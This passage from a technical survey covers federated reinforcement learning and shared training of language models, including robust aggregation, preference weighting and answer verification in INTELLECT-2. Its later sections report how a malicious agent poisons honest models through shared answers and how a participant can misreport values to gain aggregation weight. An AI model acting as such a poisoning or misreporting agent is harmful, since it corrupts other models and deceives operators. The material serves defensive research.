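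Touat and colleagues find an approximate median without a central server. For each parameter, the participants jointly count how many of their values are at or below a chosen number, without revealing who has which value. In the example with five updates, only one value is at or below 0, so the median must be higher than 0. All five are at or below 50, so the median is at most 50. Each count halves the remaining range, so 11 counts narrow a range of −100 to 100 enough to determine the median to within 0.1. A malicious participant can change each count by at most one.

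Small committees do the counting, so the method scales to a million participants, and it tolerates malicious ones if they make up less than a quarter of the total. Each count includes random noise to hide any one participant's contribution. The amount of noise does not depend on the number of participants, so it hardly matters with a million but could make a count of 30 useless. The method also still computes a coordinate-wise median, the rule under which reward on Lunar Lander fell to −33.3.

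The voting ensemble is simpler to combine with secure aggregation. Its theorem holds even if each group uses the plain mean, so the server would need to see only one sum per group. Five groups in full agreement would then tolerate two malicious agents. The server could also test each group's policy before letting it vote. However, a sum over six agents reveals more about each agent than a sum over 30. Fang and colleagues' results also show that groups with plain averaging do not withstand nine malicious agents.

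Secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing individual agents' updates, but it doesn't stop the server from applying the wrong rule or leaving out honest updates. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), the server publishes a proof, which anyone can check, that it measured the similarity of the updates correctly, excluded those below the threshold and averaged the rest.

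### How many attackers are realistic?

Fang and colleagues tested three small simulated tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 16 or 64 units. Each reward is an average over ten test episodes, which does not show how much results vary between training runs. That variation can be large. In one of Zheng and Chen's settings without groups, the attacked agents averaged 57 points more than the honest ones over three seeds. Cart Pole's maximum return is 500, so two defenses that reach it may still differ on harder tasks.

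The most important assumption is that 30% of agents are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that such shares are unrealistic for federated learning on phones. The studies they review assume 20% to 50%, but they consider at most 0.01% plausible for attackers who alter updates and 0.1% for attackers who only poison data. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. At the researchers' estimate of $25 per device, that would cost over $6 billion. Even 0.01% would cost $2.5 million, plus the cost of engineers to maintain the malicious software.

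Large systems also select only a few agents per round. If the server picks 50 agents at random and 0.01% of all agents are malicious, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious agent. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, nine of the 30 agents were malicious.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested plain averaging with these smaller shares on three classification tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

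| | No attack | 0.1% with poisoned data | 0.01% with altered updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchases | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper concludes that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but this overstates its robustness, since one malicious agent in 10,000 lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. The paper's case for simple defenses is stronger. With a limit on the length of updates, or with another robust rule, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings even when 1% of agents were malicious.

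These estimates assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) distinguishes two threats studied in research on poisoning. Taking over real devices is expensive, so an attacker may control less than 1% of them. Fake participants are cheap because one computer can emulate many phones, and they could make up more than 10% of a system that does not check identities. Both papers, which share Houmansadr as an author, agree that well-protected services such as Google's keyboard are hard to flood with fakes. Systems built on third-party software may have no such protection.

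The newest study, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that laboratory tests exaggerate the danger. When Chen and colleagues repeated known attacks under more practical conditions, several became unstable or lost much of their effect. They also criticise attacks that require knowledge of honest agents' updates. By that standard, FedPG-BR's reward of 242.6 is more informative than 101.4, although it is still less than half of what honest training achieved. Random selection also protects a system. In their example, the server picks 10 of 100 agents per round, and an attacker needs about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round.

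Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, where a false value can spread through honest agents' targets. Many proposed uses of federated reinforcement learning also involve far fewer participants than a keyboard app. One malicious agent makes up 3.3% of a group of 30 and a third of a fleet of three cars. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that altered updates are unlikely in small groups of banks or hospitals, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. But a contract does not stop an outsider from breaking into one member's systems, and it offers little protection if the agents are consumer devices.

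The two sides also disagree about which attacks are practical. Fang and colleagues leave out attacks that manipulate rewards or environments because they consider such attacks often impractical. Shejwalkar and colleagues think poisoned data could affect ten times as many participants as altered updates, because the attacker does not have to break into the software. False readings may well be the easier attack with a robot or connected sensor, since its owner can tamper with its surroundings.

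Few operators seem to use the defenses so far. Of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only those from IBM and Alibaba include a robust rule such as Krum. Five do not list secure aggregation, so it would not stop their servers from at least limiting the size of each update.

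## What changes when the shared policy is a language model?

Agents can train a language model together much as they would train a robot's controller, but they have more choice about what to send. In some systems, the server still averages the agents' changes to the model. In others, agents send only scores for the server's answers. Agents can also send only answers generated by their own copies of the model, and these are easier to check than gradients.

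### Text as state, tokens as actions

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It is therefore a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is that text with the chosen token added to the end.

Because each generated token is added to the text in the same way for every agent, environments can differ only in how often each prompt appears and what reward each answer gets. As in the earlier case where only rewards differ, the best shared policy for a prompt maximizes the agents' mean reward, with each agent weighted by how often it gets that prompt. This no longer holds once the model uses tools or talks with users, because tools and users can reply differently to different agents.

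In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Training then maximises

E[ r(x,y) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where r is the score of answer y to prompt x. The second term measures how far the policy π has moved from a frozen reference copy, which discourages odd text that happens to score well. For mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0, so no reward model is necessary.

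PPO, the actor-critic algorithm from earlier sections, also trains a value network that estimates the reward from the unfinished text. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, start this network as a copy of the language model, so training involves two large networks. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without it. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and every token in answer i gets the same advantage,

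Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

With PPO, agents can share any combination of the policy, the value network and the reward model. GRPO has no value network to average, so false value estimates can't spread through honest agents' training targets. Bad behavior can still spread if honest agents learn it from the shared model or from each other's answers.

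### Averaging changes to the model

In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2024), five agents used PPO to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Each agent had about 10,000 reviews and its own weighting of sentiment and fluency in the reward. A sentiment classifier stood in for human feedback. The server averaged the agents' changes after every five local passes, and the mean reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds. Federated training overtook central training after about 1,500 samples, but the experiment used only one random seed, so this lead may be due to chance.

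The paper's convergence theorem has two weaknesses. It guarantees a result within ε of the optimum only if the weight on human feedback shrinks in proportion to ε, and it leaves out drift. In the earlier example with two quadratic losses, training with ten local steps at the theorem's learning rate settles at 0.69 instead of 0.75. Adding more copies of the same two agents does not change this, although the theorem implies that the error should vanish.

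*Fed-GRPO* tested larger models on mathematics. Each of five agents trained on problems of a different difficulty for 12 rounds of five local steps. The table shows the mean score on five tests, in percent.

| | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.4 | 60.4 |
| Each agent alone | 37.5 | 64.4 |
| Averaged, equal weights | 36.4 | 65.4 |
| Averaged, weighted by data size | 37.1 | 65.7 |
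| Full method | 39.1 | 66.4 |
| All data in one place | 40.2 | 66.4 |

Plain averaging did worse than training alone with one model and better with the other. It also did better on programming tasks. Differences of about a point are uncertain because the scores come from each method's best checkpoint and the tables don't show the spread across training runs.

The full method weights each agent by the standard deviation of its rewards. If a share p of an agent's answers to a prompt is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half are correct. Agents whose problems are far too easy or too hard therefore get little weight. This weighting alone raised the smaller model's score from 37.1 to 38.0. The rest of the gain came from having each agent concentrate on prompts where it scored below the group's average. *FGRPO* (2026) instead weights agents by their relative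 improvement and reached 38.5 and 65.8 in the same comparison.

As with other performance-based weights, an agent could increase its weight by reporting a false value. If four agents report a standard deviation of 0.2 and a fifth falsely reports 0.5, the highest possible value for right-or-wrong rewards, the fifth gets 38% of the weight.

Sending all parameters of the smaller model takes 6.8 gigabytes per agent per round. More than 96% of the parameters did not change during local training, and sending only those that did reduced the traffic to 0.65 gigabytes. Rounding probably explains much of the lack of change. The 16-bit numbers in use hold only two to three significant digits, so a change of 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 is lost. Sending only half of the changed parameters halved the remaining traffic and left the score at 39.0.

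Agents can also freeze the model and train adapters. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices, B and A, whose product the agent adds to a frozen weight matrix. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 entries and an adapter of rank 16, the agent sends about 66,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. According to *FedMOA* (2026), recent work on federated language models has concentrated on such parameter-efficient methods. But averaging B and A separately does not average their products. If one agent has B = 1 and A = 3 and another has B = 3 and A = 1, both change the weight by 3, but the averaged adapter has B = 2 and A = 2 and changes it by 4.

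### Whose preferences does the model follow?

Agents with different opinions can share a reward model and let the server train the language model. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) describes FedBiscuit, in which agents with private preference data train several selectors, models that pick the better of two answers. The server assigns a separate group of agents to each selector. If agents chose for themselves, some selectors would have few agents and could overfit. The server then uses the finished selectors to build a common set of preferences for improving the language model.

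In the system of Srewa and colleagues, the server's model writes all the answers. Each agent represents a group of people, such as a country, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for every answer. The server combines these scores into one reward for PPO, so the aggregation rule decides whose preferences count. Suppose three groups score two answers:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | Minimum |
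|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.67** | 0.2 |
| Answer B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | **0.6** |

A scores higher by the mean and B by the minimum. The adaptive rule in *APPA* gives each group a weight proportional to exp(−h/0.1), where h is a running average of the group's past scores. It then combines the weighted scores with a formula that behaves almost like a weighted mean, but switches to the plain mean when the groups' scores are nearly equal. If groups 1 and 2 have an h of 0.8 and group 3 has 0.6, group 3 gets 79% of the weight and B wins. If all three have the same h, A wins.

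The minimum does not necessarily protect the group that is worst off overall, because the server takes it separately for each question. Suppose one policy scores 1 for group A and 0.4 for group B on one question, and the reverse on another, so both groups average 0.7. A second policy scores 0.5 for both groups on each question. The minimum rule ranks the second policy higher, because its minimum on each question is 0.5 rather than 0.4, although both groups are worse off with it.

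Srewa and colleagues tested the rules on multiple-choice opinion surveys. The model had to predict either the share of people choosing each option or the ranking of the options. In each cell, the first number is the average score over all groups and the second is the score of the worst-off group.

| | Mean | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, shares, Gemma (2 billion parameters) | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
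| Countries, shares, Qwen (0.6 billion) | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking, Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, ranking, Llama (3 billion) | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| US groups, ranking, Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, ranking, Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

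With countries, the adaptive rule was best on both measures, and in the third row it raised the worst group's score by 28% compared with the mean. With US groups, the results were mixed. The mean gave the highest average score with Gemma, and the minimum raised the worst group's score the most with Llama.

The adaptive rule often beat the mean on the average score, which is surprising because the mean rule maximises that score. Part of the difference may therefore come from chance variation in training. In the second row, the model trained with the mean scored no better than before reinforcement learning (0.730), so that run failed for every group and is weak evidence about fairness. The tables do not show how much scores varied across repeated runs. The scores also measure agreement with another model's predictions of each group's opinions, which also supplied the training rewards.

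An earlier experiment found less of an advantage. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki's *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained a Gemma model on the countries' opinions with a similar adaptive rule. When the reward was closeness to each country's answer shares, the mean, the minimum and the adaptive rule all ended at an average distance of 0.05, with 0.06 for the worst-off country. Following the most satisfied country instead lowered the average distance to 0.03 but raised the worst to 0.07. For ranking, the paper's text reports a worst-group score of 0.61 for the adaptive rule, but its table lists 0.61 as the average and 0.45 as the worst-group score, compared with 0.47 under the mean.

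None of these tests included dishonest groups. With the mean, one of eight groups can shift the reward by at most one eighth, because scores lie between 0 and 1, but with the minimum, any group can reduce an answer's reward to 0 by reporting 0. The adaptive rule is also vulnerable because it gives more weight to groups that report lower scores. Under its formula, a group that reports scores averaging 0.1 while the other seven average 0.8 would get 99% of the weight.

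### Sending answers to a central trainer

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters using computers that anyone could contribute. These computers were the agents, and they only wrote answers to mathematics and programming problems. Trusted central machines then trained the model on the pooled answers with GRPO. The agents took no local steps, so they couldn't drift apart, and the server had no updates to aggregate. This design offers no privacy, because the trainer receives every problem and every answer. It is meant to spread the computation, and the agents did about 4.5 times as much of it as the trainer.

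Each training step used 16 answers to each of 256 problems. At 10,000 tokens per answer and four bytes per token, one step's answers take up about 160 megabytes, whereas the model takes up 62 gigabytes. Every agent still had to download each new version of the model, which took 14 minutes on average, so agents wrote answers with a version at least two steps old. In a preliminary test with a smaller model, delays of up to four steps did not slow learning. Old answers are less of a problem than the stale gradients in Gorila, because the trainer computes each gradient with its current model.

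The trained model scored slightly higher than its starting point, QwQ-32B, in mathematics and programming. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on a 2024 mathematics competition, from 64.8 to 64.9 on the 2025 edition and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a programming test. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. There was no central training run for comparison, so the experiment shows that the design works at this size but not how much quality is lost relative to central training. The successor, INTELLECT-3, used up to 512 H200 graphics processors for reinforcement learning, according to the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*.

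### Checking contributed answers

To check a gradient fully, a server would have to repeat the agent's training on the same data. Checking where an answer came from is much easier. In the system of Jaghouar and colleagues, trusted validators made four main checks:

- Each agent sends a compact fingerprint of the network's internal state as it writes. The validator recomputes this up to 100 times faster than the agent can write the answer, which exposes a different or compressed model.
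- The token probabilities and the way the answer ends must fit the current model.
- A fixed formula assigns the problems, so agents can't pick easy ones.
- Reported rewards must lie within the possible range.

An agent that fails is removed and penalized. Because agents don't know which answers the validators will examine, random checks are enough to discourage cheating. Making the fingerprints slows the agents down by only about 1%. These checks verify how an answer was produced, but not whether its content is harmless.

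That gap matters in systems without a central trainer, where agents exchange answers and each trains its own model on them. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested four 1.5-billion-parameter models in this setup, one of them malicious. They tried two defenses. The first rejects answers containing tokens the shared model would be very unlikely to write, and the second has a separate language model judge each answer. All results are averages over five seeds.

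| Effect on honest models | Without defense | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase in answers | almost 100% of answers | prevented | prevented |
| False arithmetic | about 90% | not prevented | disappeared after about 50 iterations |
| Use of an untrusted code library | over 50% | prevented | prevented |
| Needlessly long answers | length more than doubled | not prevented | not prevented |

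Such damage is hard to detect from the reward, which depends only on the final answer and the format. A smaller share of malicious agents did less harm when all agents answered the same prompts, but it spread the false arithmetic almost as well when each agent answered its own. Having several agents answer every prompt is therefore safer.

The judge also rejected about a quarter of correct, honest solutions. A larger judge was not always better, since one with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of answers containing the irrelevant phrase, while one with 14 billion accepted 4%. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defenses. They advise against discarding answers with unusual rewards, because a model early in training depends on its few lucky successes. Robust aggregation rules have the same weakness, since they can discard useful updates when only a few agents have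 learned something useful.

The token check requires all agents to use the same model. *Sharing is Caring* (2025) describes a network in which any compatible policy, in principle even a human, can contribute answers. Each agent has to filter the answers it receives, but an unlikely answer may simply come from a different model.

### Which findings carry over?

*FedMOA* points out that earlier federated reinforcement learning was largely limited to small or linear models. Some of the earlier findings have now reappeared with language models. Plain averaging can be worse than training alone when agents' data differ, unequal weights can help, and a minority of malicious agents can change what honest ones do.

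None of these studies varies the number of language-model agents to measure a speed-up, corrects for drift, compares sharing the value network with keeping it local, or tests robust aggregation rules on manipulated updates. Fan and colleagues mention median-based rules as an option but use the plain mean, although Fan also led the work on FedPG-BR.

The small control tasks may be a poor guide to how a median would behave here, because updates to language models are so sparse. Suppose each of five agents changes a random 3.8% of the parameters, about the share in *Fed-GRPO*. Then 18% of the parameters are changed by at least one agent, but only 0.05% by three or more. A coordinate-wise median would discard nearly everything, as in the earlier example where each agent had visited a different state. Real changes probably overlap more than random ones, so the loss would be smaller.
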